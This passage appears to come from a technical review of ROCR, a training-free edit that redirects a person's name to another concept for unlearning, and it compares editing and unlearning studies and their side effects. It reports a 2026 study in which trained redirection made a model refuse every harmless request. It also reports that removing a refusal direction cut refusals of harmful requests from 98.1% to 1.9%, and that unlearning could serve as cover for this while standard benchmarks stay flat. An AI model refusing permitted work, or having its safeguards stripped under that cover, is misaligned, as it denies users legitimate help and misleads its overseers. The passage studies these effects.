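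Compared with an obscure destination, a famous one makes the errors easier to notice and seems to suppress the target better. But many edits would probably use the same few celebrities, so a model with a hundred redirected people might make false claims about Trump in a hundred different contexts.

### A fictional destination

Ye and colleagues suggest a way around this but haven't built it. A developer could include text about an invented entity, called a fictional anchor entity, in the model's original training as a destination for later edits. Anyone who deploys the model could then redirect unwanted concepts to that entity within seconds, and the text about it could control what the model says.

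Using an anchor as the destination would end the false claims about the destination, since the anchor wouldn't exist. Claims about the target could still be false, depending on what the training texts contain. If they gave the anchor a detailed biography, the model would give King a fictional birthplace. This might be worse than giving him Trump's, because a reader couldn't recognise it. If the texts repeatedly stated that no information about the anchor is available, the edited model might say the same about King, which would be close to an honest refusal.

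The popularity results give reason to doubt that an anchor with no biography would suppress the old facts well. Chaho, about whom the model presumably knows least, was the weakest destination among the four people. If suppression needs a lot of competing knowledge, an anchor with no biography might fail for the same reason. But a person who rarely appears in the training data is different from an entity that appears often, always with the statement that nothing is known about it. The model might strongly associate such an entity with being unknown, and that association could compete with the old facts as well as Trump's career does.

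Without any new training, a developer could put an invented name into the sentences that ROCR uses to record the destination. Chat models can often respond that they don't recognise a name, and the edit might carry this response over to King. Dang and colleagues describe a trained method by Shen and colleagues (2025) that uses the same idea. It moves hidden states toward those that the model produces for questions about fictitious entities, so that the model can't answer but still writes coherently. There seems to be no published test of ROCR with an invented name.

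### When the destination brings its own behaviour

The choice of destination can also change how a model behaves on prompts unrelated to the target. The clearest evidence comes from the 2026 study by Dang and colleagues, which concerns trained redirection. Their method works like RMU but replaces the random vector with the direction of a chosen concept. For an unwanted text with the original hidden state $h$, the training aims at

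$$h + c\,\lambda_W$$

where $\lambda_W$ is the direction and $c$ sets the strength. A second part of the training keeps the hidden states of ordinary Wikipedia text where they were. To find the direction for, say, truthfulness, they train a simple classifier to separate hidden states of true answers from those of false ones and use its weights.

Before Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it refused 3.8% of a set of harmless instructions. After training with the refusal direction as the destination, it refused all of them. With a random vector as the destination, it refused only 4.8%. In Zephyr-7B, using the refusal direction raised refusals from 8.6% to 37.5%.

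Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. A developer who ran just the usual tests, MMLU and the forget set, would have concluded that the model was working well, although it now refused every harmless request in the refusal test. The refusal rates come from matching standard phrases, which is crude, but the rise from 3.8% to 100% is too large to be explained by matching errors.

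Other directions had other effects:

- With a truthfulness direction, Mistral-7B's scores on the open-ended part of TruthfulQA rose by 12.7 points on average, compared with 0.8 for a random vector. These scores measure how much the wording overlaps with reference answers, so they are an imperfect measure of truth. Accuracy on the multiple-choice part rose by 6.6 points.
- With a direction from negative toward positive sentiment, the share of negative film reviews that Zephyr-7B labelled correctly fell from 82.5% to 43.9%.
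- With a direction taken from prompts that ask for a country's capital, Zephyr-7B named the right capital in 69.0% of cases without being told the task, up from 24.6%.

Redirecting a concept to a random vector usually had a small effect, but not always. In one run on Mistral-7B, the model answered with neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of the positive reviews.

Dang and colleagues warn that someone could use unlearning as a cover for making a model less truthful or less willing to refuse harmful requests. In a companion experiment, removing the refusal direction instead of adding it cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. They add that a developer could instead choose a destination that makes the model more honest.

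These numbers probably overstate what a single ROCR edit would do. The trained method changes the model's response to thousands of texts about broad subjects, and the weights can change in any way that lowers the training loss. A ROCR edit affects other prompts only to the extent that their keys overlap with the target's. Where they do overlap, the refusal variant could still make the model decline a harmless question about someone else.

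## What else changes after a single edit?

A ROCR edit also makes the model slightly worse at questions it should still answer. Ye and colleagues measured this on ORT's retain set, which contains questions about knowledge the model should keep, using the same four formats and probability score as for the target. The table's last column gives the range of results for the four trained methods.

| Model and format | Before | After ROCR | Change with ROCR | Change with the trained methods |
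|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, direct question | 58.86% | 56.82% | −3.47% | −6.35% (NPO) to −48.11% (rejection tuning) |
| Llama3, fill-in-the-blank | 80.79% | 74.47% | −7.82% | −20.42% (DPO) to −29.11% (rejection tuning) |
| Llama3, multiple choice | 60.72% | 58.82% | −3.13% | −1.20% (DPO) to −8.35% (gradient ascent) |
| Llama3, spelled-out answer | 43.64% | 42.84% | −1.83% | −4.22% (gradient ascent) to −13.91% (rejection tuning) |
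| Mistral, direct question | 69.78% | 64.73% | −7.24% | −13.49% (rejection tuning) to −27.39% (NPO) |
| Mistral, fill-in-the-blank | 77.32% | 72.35% | −6.43% | −15.99% (gradient ascent) to −35.37% (rejection tuning) |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 56.62% | 55.52% | −1.94% | −0.76% (NPO) to −12.19% (rejection tuning) |
| Mistral, spelled-out answer | 26.79% | 27.66% | +3.25% | +7.43% (rejection tuning) to −71.56% (NPO) |

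ROCR does the least damage in five of the eight rows. In the other three, the methods that did less damage suppressed the target by less than 5%, if at all. ROCR's gain on Mistral's spelled-out answers is less than one percentage point and may well be noise.

### Where the retain questions come from

ORT's retain set has 5,533 direct questions and 5,846 fill-in-the-blank questions. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote two neighbour sets of exactly these sizes for *RWKU*, to test whether unlearning a famous person damages closely related knowledge. ORT is based on RWKU, so these are almost certainly the same questions. Ye and colleagues then used a Gemini model to turn them into multiple-choice and spelled-out versions.

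Jin and colleagues found each target's neighbours by taking the links on its Wikipedia page and filtering them by popularity and with the help of GPT-4. Stephen King's neighbours include the films *The Shawshank Redemption* and *The Shining*, with questions about who directed the first and what the hotel in the second is called. After unlearning King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance. This is a harder test than unrelated trivia, which makes ROCR's small losses more impressive.

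Other choices made the test easier. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama3-8B could already answer, mostly about popular things. This leaves out facts the model barely knows, which it might lose after even a small shift in a hidden state. The instructions for writing the questions also rule out any that involve the target, so King's name, which triggers the edit most strongly, should almost never appear in the questions about his neighbours. The retain set therefore measures how far the edit leaks to other keys through their overlap with King's, but not what happens to other facts when King's name is in the same text.

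Jin and colleagues also tested trained methods on these questions, which provides a rough outside check. They too used Llama3-8B-Instruct and averaged over 100 targets, one at a time. When they trained all the weights with NPO, scores fell by 73% on direct questions about the target and 61% on fill-in-the-blank questions, almost the same as ROCR's 71% and 60%. But the scores for the neighbours fell by 18% and 21%, compared with 3.5% and 7.8% for ROCR. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Jin and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, not the answer's probability. Still, the scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

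Part of ROCR's advantage may come from editing early layers. Jin and colleagues trained four consecutive layers at a time and found that training early layers gave better unlearning without affecting neighbouring knowledge. They suggest this may be because it distorts the meaning of keywords related to the target, which is close to what ROCR is designed to do.

### What an average can hide

Each target has about 28 direct neighbour questions. ROCR's average loss on Llama3 is about 3.6%. If all the answers started out equally likely, an edit could cause that loss by destroying one answer and leaving the other 27 untouched. It could also cause it by making every answer 3.6% less likely, which no user would notice.

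The losses could also be concentrated on a few targets. ROCR's average loss of 7.82% on fill-in-the-blank questions could arise if about 92 of the 100 edits did no harm and the other eight eliminated every correct answer about the target's neighbours. Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others. These extremes are unlikely, but the published averages are consistent with all of them. A developer who wants to remove one person needs to know how bad the worst case is. Ye and colleagues must have had the individual scores to compute the averages, so they could easily have listed the most damaged neighbours.

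### What the general tests can detect

Ye and colleagues also ran MMLU, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA on the edited models. They report that ROCR stayed closest to the unedited model on all three benchmarks, but they show the results only in bar charts without numbers.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a large drop would indicate broad damage to the model's knowledge. TruthfulQA can show whether the model picks popular misconceptions more often. TriviaQA is probably the most informative of the three because the model must write the answer itself. Rejection tuning and DPO had little effect on the two multiple-choice tests but clearly lowered the TriviaQA score. Ye and colleagues describe TriviaQA as a test of reading comprehension, but RWKU's prompt for it contains no document. If they used that prompt, the test measures how well the model recalls facts.

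These tests are small. For each target, RWKU uses 171 questions from MMLU (three per subject), 100 from TriviaQA and 50 from TruthfulQA. If Ye and colleagues used the same samples, the tests would almost certainly miss damage to a narrow topic such as American horror fiction.

They also left out RWKU's reasoning test, a set of 27 difficult tasks called Big-Bench Hard. One of Jin and colleagues' own results suggests that this omission matters. When they steered Llama3's hidden states toward ignorance of the target, the MMLU score only fell from 65.7 to 64.8, but the reasoning score fell from 42.3 to 26.3 and the TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 17.9. ROCR should do much less damage, since it mainly acts at one name, but a stable MMLU score alone wouldn't prove that.

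### Can one edit break the whole model?

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that a single ROME edit sometimes ruined a language model's performance on unrelated tasks. The average scores for ROCR couldn't rule out rare failures of this kind. If one edit in 100 lowered a model's MMLU score from 65% to 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options, the average would fall by only 0.4 points, which would be hard to see in a bar chart.

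However, the cause of the ROME failures makes them unlikely to recur in ROCR. *The Fall of ROME*, a follow-up by the same group from the same year, traced the collapses to an inconsistency in how ROME's code handled the key. One part of the formula used the subject's key averaged over different preceding texts, while another used its key with no preceding text. The two keys are usually similar, but they can be very different when the subject is the first token of a text. The formula divides by a product of the two, so the weight change becomes enormous if this product is close to zero.

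Suppose that $C$ is the identity, the average key is $(1,0)^\top$ and the key without preceding text is $(0.01, 1)^\top$. Their dot product is 0.01. If the code had used the average key in both places, the dot product would have been 1, so the inconsistency makes the weight change about 100 times too large. Using keys with preceding text throughout prevented the collapses.

ROCR's published formula uses one average key throughout, and in the chat format there is always something in front of the name. It also divides by $1+s$, which can't be less than one. In fact, the size of the weight change is

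$$\|\Delta\|_F = \frac{\sqrt{s}}{1+s}\,\|R\| \le \frac{1}{2}\|R\|$$

with equality at $s=1$. At each edited layer, the change can therefore never exceed half the length of the shift from King to Trump. A change of this size can still do harm if it affects the wrong keys, but it can't explode as it did in ROME. As an extra check, a developer could measure the model's perplexity on ordinary text after each edit, since the 2024 experiments found that it closely tracks this kind of damage.

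### When the target's name is in the text

RWKU's neighbour questions don't test what happens when a person mentions Stephen King and then asks about something else, and the evidence from fact editing is worrying. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (2023), Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to make a GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. The model then also answered "Rome" to a prompt about Barack Obama's birthplace if a sentence about the Louvre came before it. When they put the edited subject in front of the questions in a standard specificity test, they found far more damage than the original test had shown.

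Later work suggests that attention is the main cause. Wang, Tang and colleagues found in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) that after an edit, attention heads gave too much weight to the edited entity wherever it appeared in the text. Limiting this shift in attention reduced the damage.

The same could happen with ROCR, because attention at later tokens can read King's altered hidden state. The effect might be milder than with ROME, since the standard edit moves that state toward one the model produces naturally. The refusal variant's effect may be closer to ROME's. One could test this by putting a sentence such as "Stephen King wrote the novel" before each neighbour question and rerunning the retain test.

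A related problem arises in texts that mention both the target and the destination. King has often criticised Trump in public. After the edit, the hidden states at the two names would be more alike, and a summary of a news story about one of their exchanges might attribute one man's words to the other. None of the 16 published answers comes from a prompt that names both men.

### Namesakes, relatives and the destination itself

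A British economist is also called Stephen King. If a user asks about him by name alone, the model gets exactly the tokens that trigger the edit. Words before the name, such as "the economist", might change the key enough to weaken the redirection, but words after it can't. Tabitha King, a novelist and the wife of the edit's target, has a different first name, but her name ends in the same token, so the overlap between her key and his may be unusually large. The retain set includes such people only if they are popular links on the target's Wikipedia page, and the paper reports no separate results for them.

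Facts about the destination are probably safer. If Trump's key overlaps with King's projected key, and $c$ is the share of the shift that results, his average hidden state becomes

$$h_t + c\,(h_t - h_f)$$

For a positive $c$, this moves Trump further from King, so he shouldn't take on King's attributes. A large overshoot could still make answers about him worse. Ye and colleagues didn't separately test facts about the destination, although all the edits in their main experiments used the same one.

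### Consequences that don't follow

Facts depend on one another, so changing one should change others. If a fact edit moves King's birthplace to Seattle, the model's answer for his birth state should change to Washington. Cohen and colleagues called these further changes ripple effects and built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test for them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The editing methods of the time often changed the edited fact but not the facts that depend on it. A simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged did best.

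It's less clear what the right consequences of a redirection would be. A fact edit describes a possible world, such as one where King was born in Seattle, but there is no sensible world where Stephen King is Donald Trump and the film of *The Shining* is unchanged. RWKU specifies that the model should forget who wrote King's books. But ROCR acts on his name, which "Who wrote *Carrie*?" doesn't contain. The edited model might correctly start its answer with "Stephen King", which would trigger the edit, and then describe him as a businessman.

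Questions that depend on facts about King but don't name him could produce similar contradictions. To answer which state the author of *Carrie* was born in, the model has to link the book to King and King to Maine. The key at the token "Carrie" corresponds to the book, so the edit may have little effect there. If the model's answers place the author of *Carrie* in Maine and Stephen King in Queens, they are less coherent than those of a model with no information about either. ORT has no questions designed to test this.

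Fact edits can fail on such questions for another reason. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2025), by a team that included all three ROCR authors, found that edited models assign far too much probability to the inserted answer, even when the question asks for something else. A model with the Seattle edit might then answer "Seattle" when someone asks which state King was born in.

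The standard version of ROCR doesn't train toward any particular answer, so it can't overfit in quite this way. But the best-known facts about the destination may similarly appear in answers where they don't belong. When Ye and colleagues mentioned King's National Medal of Arts and asked for his pseudonym, the edited model denied his influence on the horror genre and called him a businessman and the 45th president. The printed part of the reply doesn't include a pseudonym. The refusal variant is more prone to overfitting because it searches for a vector that produces one specific phrase.

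### Concepts that also have good uses

A person who wants to be removed from a model wants it to lose everything about them, but losing everything about a topic like phishing would also block legitimate requests. If a developer redirected "phishing" to "gardening", a criminal who wanted help writing a fake email would get advice about gardening, and so would a company that wanted to teach its staff to recognise one.

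Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a test for this problem from 68 concepts with both harmful and benign uses. Each of its 2,583 pairs has a harmful request and a benign one about the same concept, with reference responses. The largest groups concern cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. Kale and Harris measure success by contextual separation, which is the average helpfulness of replies to the benign requests minus the average harmfulness of replies to the harmful ones. If both scores are 0.9 before an edit and redirecting the whole concept lowers both to 0.1, the separation is zero before and after. An ideal method would lower only the harmfulness score, giving a separation of 0.8.

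Kale and Harris trained four models on both halves of the pairs, then made them unlearn the harmful half using four existing methods, but not ROCR. One method combined gradient ascent on the harmful texts with ordinary training on the benign ones. With Qwen-2.5-32B, it lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the harmful reference answers from 0.59 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overlap for benign answers also fell, from 0.68 to 0.12, which is below the 0.39 the model had scored before any of this training. So the method removed more than the benign knowledge the experiment had added, even though it was training the model to keep it. Wording affects this score, but a fall this large probably reflects much worse answers.

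ROCR would probably do even worse on this task, because its edit responds to the word "phishing" and hardly at all to the asker's purpose. Responding mainly to the word should make the edit work however a question is phrased, but it also means the criminal and the trainer would get much the same shift.

A developer could try adding the keys of benign uses to the ones that $P$ protects. Suppose the harmful key is $(2,1)^\top$ and the benign key is $(2,0)^\top$. Protecting the benign key lowers $s$ from 5 to 1, and the harmful use still gets 50% of the shift instead of 83%. But if the harmful key is $(2,0.1)^\top$, $s$ falls to 0.01 and the harmful use gets only 1% of the shift, so the protection almost cancels the edit.

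Harmful and benign uses of a concept may be hardest to tell apart in early layers. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that harmful and benign requests share most of their representation there and separate mainly in deeper layers. He therefore edits the last quarter of the layers, whereas ROCR works best in fairly shallow ones.

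One of his two methods is training-free. It collects the main directions of activations on hazardous texts, takes out the directions used by benign requests, and subtracts what remains from the weights:

$$W' = W - W P_f P_b^{\perp}$$

Here $P_f$ keeps the main hazardous directions and $P_b^{\perp}$ removes the main benign ones. Unlike ROCR, this method edits attention matrices, removes many directions at once and does not redirect them to another concept. It is still the closest published test of whether a null-space projection can protect the benign uses of a concept.

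Ronchetti notes that in every setting where accuracy on hazardous questions dropped substantially, MMLU accuracy dropped as well. On IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, with protection for the directions that carry 95% of the benign activations' squared length, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 38.4% to 31.5%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 52.4% to 41.1%. The losses were smaller on Google's Gemma-3-4B, where cybersecurity accuracy fell from 41.1% to 39.1% and MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to 54.6%.

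At least 99.6% of the benign requests in both tests still got a reply. But this score counts any reply that isn't a refusal, even an incorrect one. It would be useless for evaluating ROCR, because a model that answered every question about phishing with tips on roses would still get a perfect score.

The edit also weakened some refusals. Based on the published scores, Gemma appears to have complied with about 41% of the harmful requests after the edit at the same setting, up from 31% before it. The source is a single-author preprint on small models, but the result is a reason to count refusals after a ROCR edit too. Dang and colleagues saw large changes in refusals after trained redirection while MMLU scores barely moved, so the general tests in the ROCR paper could easily miss such a change.

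## What happens when many edits are made to one model?

Ye and colleagues tested ROCR on one target at a time. A developer who receives a hundred removal requests would have to make a hundred edits to the same weights, and nobody seems to have published a test of this. The evidence on accumulated edits comes from studies that edit single facts, including several that try to replace answers with refusals.

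### How edits add up

Each redirection adds an outer product to the weights, and a sum of $n$ outer products can have rank up to $n$. A single edit changes the output only for keys with a component along one direction, and the keys for many names may be almost at right angles to it. After a hundred edits there can be a hundred such directions, so fewer names have keys almost at right angles to all of them.

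Targets can also disturb each other. Suppose King's key is $(3,0)^\top$, another horror writer's key is $(1.8, 2.4)^\top$, the projection removes nothing, and both men need the same shift $R$ to reach Trump. For each of them $s = 9$, so his own edit delivers 90% of the shift. The overlap between the keys is 5.4, so each edit also moves the other man by 54%. The total depends on how the developer combines the two edits:

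| Procedure | King's total shift | Other writer's total shift |
|---|---|---|
| Compute both edits on the unedited model and add them | 144% | 144% |
| Edit King, measure the other writer again, then edit him | 115% | 95% |
| Solve for both edits at once | 94% | 94% |

In the second row, King's edit also moves the other writer 54% of the way to Trump. The second edit covers the rest, but it pushes King past Trump. ROCR leaves out AlphaEdit's term for protecting earlier edits. With that term included, editing the two men in sequence gives the same result as the last row.

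*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives a general version of this result for AlphaEdit. If $\Delta_j$ is the total weight change after $j$ edits and $r_{j+1}$ is the next shift, planned on the unedited model, then the update

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + (r_{j+1} - \Delta_j k_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top P\,A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{j+1} k_i k_i^\top P + \mu I$$

gives exactly the weights that one large batch would give. The expression in parentheses is the part of the shift that is still missing, and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty on large changes.

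The equivalence holds only if the keys stay the same, but in ROCR the edits at layer 4 change the keys at layers 5 and 6. After fifty redirections, the keys recorded at those layers for earlier targets would be out of date, and the developer would measure the next person's keys on a model changed by the earlier edits. Trump's hidden state may have changed too, so later targets could be redirected to a slightly different state from earlier ones.

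The weights can also grow. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) analyses sequences of rank-one edits that, like ROME's, replace an old value exactly. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity, one such edit changes the squared size of the matrix as follows:

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_n^{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_n^{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}$$

The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. A larger matrix tends to return longer values, which become the old values for the next edit. In the paper's analysis, the expected squared size grows exponentially with the number of edits, and the measured sizes fit this. If each edit increased the squared size by 0.1%, it would be 2.7 times as large after 1,000 edits and about 22,000 times as large after 10,000.

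ROCR should avoid exponential growth if the developer computes every edit on the unedited model. Each edit then changes a layer's weights by at most half the length of $R$, so a hundred edits change them by at most 50 times the average length of $R$, which could still do a lot of damage.

### Turning many answers into refusals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, used fact editors to replace correct answers with variants of "I don't know". They scored the replies with ROUGE-1, which here measures the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. In one experiment, they edited 40 real-world facts in Llama2-7B, which scored 0.82 on such facts before editing. In another, they trained the model on invented sales and employment contracts until it scored 1.0, then edited 20 facts from those contracts.

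The table compares four editors with two trained methods. WISE keeps its edits in a side memory. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Real-world facts: forget | Real-world facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
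| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

ROME's forget scores were nearly perfect because the edited model could hardly answer any questions. On the real-world facts, its retain score fell quickly, to 0.27 after 20 edits and 0.04 after 40. AlphaEdit's retain score stayed between 0.67 and 0.75 from 20 to 80 edits, with no clear downward trend. Its edits also worked fairly well on rephrased questions, where the forget score rose only from 0.08 to 0.14.

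AlphaEdit did much worse on the contracts. After 40 edits, its retain score on them was 0.01, although the same model still scored 0.73 on real-world facts. In Mistral-7B, 40 contract edits reduced both scores to 0.02.

Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. Overlapping keys could be another cause, since the contracts resemble each other far more than random world facts do. The projection may also have been poor. To save computation, the researchers estimated its statistics from 1,000 text samples, whereas ROCR uses 100,000, and samples of general text wouldn't cover invented contracts anyway. Whatever the cause, a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records and then wants to remove 20 customers could have the same problem.

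The strong AlphaEdit result on real-world facts may not hold for newer models either. After 40 edits, Llama3.1-8B had a forget score of 0.52 and a retain score of 0.85, so it still had much of the unwanted knowledge.

Low scores are also a poor guide to how the refusals read. Li and colleagues saw AlphaEdit replace some answers with strange tokens, such as times of day. They then added a step before the edit, in which the model wrote a suitable refusal for each question that mentioned its subject. The edit used this refusal as the new answer. Twenty people rated the results from 1 to 5. With both AlphaEdit and WISE, the refusals became more relevant to the question. Their trustworthiness improved for AlphaEdit and fell slightly for WISE, which still ranked first. But people rated only the answers they considered forgotten, so the ratings leave out the failures. In a test with 20 facts, the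 new refusals raised WISE's forget score from 0.26 to 0.46, which means it forgot less.

### Fewer edits for the same facts

ROME breaks down after a few dozen edits, but many unwanted facts can share one refusal. Li and colleagues used this in a technique they call query merging. They joined several questions into one text and made a single edit that maps the whole text to a refusal. For 80 real-world facts, ROME gave these results:

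| Questions per edit | Number of edits | Forget | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.045 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.139 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.612 | 0.791 |

With five questions per edit, ROME came close to AlphaEdit, which scored 0.110 and 0.746 with 80 separate edits. The facts to forget were the same in every row, so the damage to the model seems to come from the number of edits. But merging ten questions into each edit left most of the knowledge that was meant to be forgotten intact. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with the longer text.

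A developer could try something similar with ROCR by averaging the keys of five people and redirecting the average. If each person's projected key has $s = 9$ and the five keys are at right angles to each other, the average key has $s = 1.8$, and each person gets 64% of the shift instead of 90%. With ten people, each would get 47%. The shift would also be the same for everyone, because it starts from the average of their hidden states. King would therefore keep whatever distinguishes him from the other four. Merging may work better for refusals than for redirection.

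### One dummy answer for hundreds of questions

In the TOFU benchmark, researchers train a model on invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. The advantage of invented authors is that one can train a reference model that has never seen the forget set. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, edited every question in a forget set containing 10% of TOFU's prompts, or 400 edits to one Llama-2-7B model. They tried three kinds of new answer:

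- the word "dummy"
- an incorrect answer in the same form as the correct one
- an avoidant answer, which says that the model has no information on the author and then mentions something else, such as a book by Jane Austen

Forget quality measures forgetting as the p-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model with the reference model. A value above 0.05 means the test can't reliably distinguish the two. ROME with the dummy answer reached 0.121, while all four trained methods stayed far below 0.05. But ROME's model utility, a combined score for everything the model should still know, was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the reference model.

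The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to correct and incorrect answers. It doesn't evaluate the text the model writes, and this model answered a question about an invented novelist with "dummy dummy dummy". A model can therefore pass the test even if its replies are clearly different from the reference model's.

The damage was greatest for the questions most like the edited ones:

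| Questions the model should still answer | ROUGE, reference model | ROUGE, ROME with "dummy" |
|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors | 0.976 | 0.089 |
| Real authors | 0.923 | 0.126 |
| Facts about the world | 0.897 | 0.626 |

We would expect this order from the overlap between keys. The edits seem to have made the model give the dummy answer to questions about authors in general, and a hundred redirections to Trump could plausibly change its answers about novelists in a similar way.

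ROME produced gibberish with the incorrect and avoidant answers. It gave the intended new answer only 5% of the time for incorrect answers and 9% for avoidant ones, compared with 98.5% for "dummy". Hossain and Kagal think the longer, more varied answers make the edits harder and that the repeated edits degrade the model. So it may be easier to give every target the same new answer, although the model can then give that answer to other questions too.

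The method that best balanced forget quality and utility put incorrect answers into the prompt as examples instead of changing the weights. It reached a forget quality of 0.249 and a utility of 0.473, but anyone who controls the prompt can remove the examples.

### Removing the old value as well

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, also map many facts to one neutral destination, usually the representation of the token that ends a text. Their method adds a condition that ROCR doesn't have, which is that the edited matrix must not return any part of the old value. To achieve this, they multiply the old weights by a matrix instead of adding an update:

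$$W' = DW, \qquad D = P_f\tilde D, \qquad P_f = I - VV^\top$$

The columns of $V$ span the old values of the unwanted facts, so $P_f$ removes those directions from the output. AlphaEdit's $P$ works on the other side of the matrix, where it removes the directions of the keys to be preserved. If $K_f$ holds the unwanted keys, $M_n$ the neutral values, and $K_0$ and $M_0$ the keys and values to keep, the solution is

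$$D = P_f(A + W)W^\top\left(W(B + I)W^\top\right)^{-1}$$

with $A = M_nK_f^\top + M_0K_0^\top$ and $B = K_fK_f^\top + K_0K_0^\top$.

The drawback is that $P_f$ acts on every output of the matrix, whichever key produced it. In the toy model, King's old value is $(4,0)^\top$, so the first entry of the edited matrix's output would always be zero. Agatha Christie's value $(1,2)^\top$ would become $(0,2)^\top$. Real models have many more directions. The hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 entries, so 50 facts block at most 1.6% of the directions, but a thousand facts could block almost a third.

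The results got worse as Lin and colleagues removed more CounterFact facts from Llama-3.2-3B. The score for neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% with ten facts removed to 14.9% with 50 and 12.2% with 1,000. Forgetting also weakened, as the average probability of the unwanted answers rose from 0.4% with 50 facts removed to 6.7% with 1,000.

ZeroUnlearn-GD, a second version for large sets, adds an update and limits it with a projection like AlphaEdit's. It enforces the condition on the old values only through a penalty. An exact solution would require inverting a matrix with millions of rows, so this version uses gradient descent to find the update. The table shows the results for 1,000 CounterFact facts in Llama-3.1-8B. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the third.

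| Method | Unwanted answer | Unwanted answer, rephrased question | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 27.70% | 22.50% | 23.35% |
| ROME | 27.30% | 22.70% | 23.17% |
| MEMIT | 5.30% | 5.55% | 19.51% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.50% | 2.85% | 15.46% |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.00% | 2.30% | 13.31% |

Methods that make the model forget more also do more damage to neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit lowers the score for neighbouring facts by 34% of its original value. ZeroUnlearn-GD lowers it by 43% and improves forgetting by half a percentage point over AlphaEdit.

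ROME's row is odd because the model had hardly changed after 1,000 edits, whereas 40 edits ruined it in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Lin and colleagues don't explain this. Their ROME edits may have been very weak, or the code may have restored the weights between edits. Either way, this row isn't good evidence that a model can withstand 1,000 ROME edits.

They also tested the smaller Llama model on RWKU's questions about famous people. On the first of three difficulty levels, the unedited model scored 39.7%. AlphaEdit lowered this only to 37.2% and ZeroUnlearn to 35.7%, reductions of 6% and 10%. ROCR achieved a 71% reduction on direct questions about such people, but the models and scoring differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, an editor that easily suppresses single facts in CounterFact can apparently do very little to suppress knowledge of a famous person, which is a reason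 for caution in applying any of these suppression results to ROCR.

### How many edits can a model withstand?

Models edited with AlphaEdit seem to remain stable for a few thousand edits under favourable conditions. Suresh and Hariharan edited up to 10,000 facts in sequence and tested the model after every 1,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original AlphaEdit experiments, and declined after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also made models worse at general language tasks and at refusing unsafe requests. Smaller models may degrade after fewer edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama3.2-1B, specificity on CounterFact had fallen from 85.1% to 60.0%.

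One cause is leakage through the projection, which Liu and colleagues found to grow with the number of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the damage in the weights. Each weight matrix has a few dominant singular directions, which it amplifies most. Over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama3, made in 100 rounds of 100, these directions barely turned at first and then rotated steadily. By the end, their highest similarity to the original directions was below 0.3, where 1 would mean no change. General language ability declined in a similar pattern. This is consistent with the rotation causing the collapse, but both could also result from the growing size of the total change to the weights.

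*BetaEdit* and *EvoEdit* refine the projection. *FedAlphaEdit* lists another method, LOKI, which handles long sequences of edits without storing the earlier ones. A simpler way to limit the growth of the weights may be to keep each new value vector about as long as the old one.

ROCR is fast enough that, when a new request arrives, the developer could instead go back to the unedited model and solve for all targets again as one batch. At 21 seconds per target, a hundred targets would take about 35 minutes, and every measurement would come from a model that hasn't drifted. The developer would have to keep the list of targets, though, which is awkward if the list is private.

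A hundred redirections is encouragingly far below the 3,000 fact edits that were made with AlphaEdit without serious harm. But 20 edits can do serious harm when the facts resemble each other, as they did with the contracts. A list of people who want to be removed from a model may be closer to the contracts than to CounterFact, because the targets are all people and the requests all use their names.

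### Many targets, one destination

If the developer redirects every target to Trump, the small shifts that each edit causes in other names can add up, because they point in the same direction. Suppose each target's projected key has a part of squared length 9 that is specific to that person and a part of squared length 0.1 that all names share. A bystander who has only the shared part gets about 1% of the shift from a single edit. If all the shifts are the same and the developer simply adds a hundred edits, the bystander gets roughly the full shift, and the model practically treats that person as Trump.

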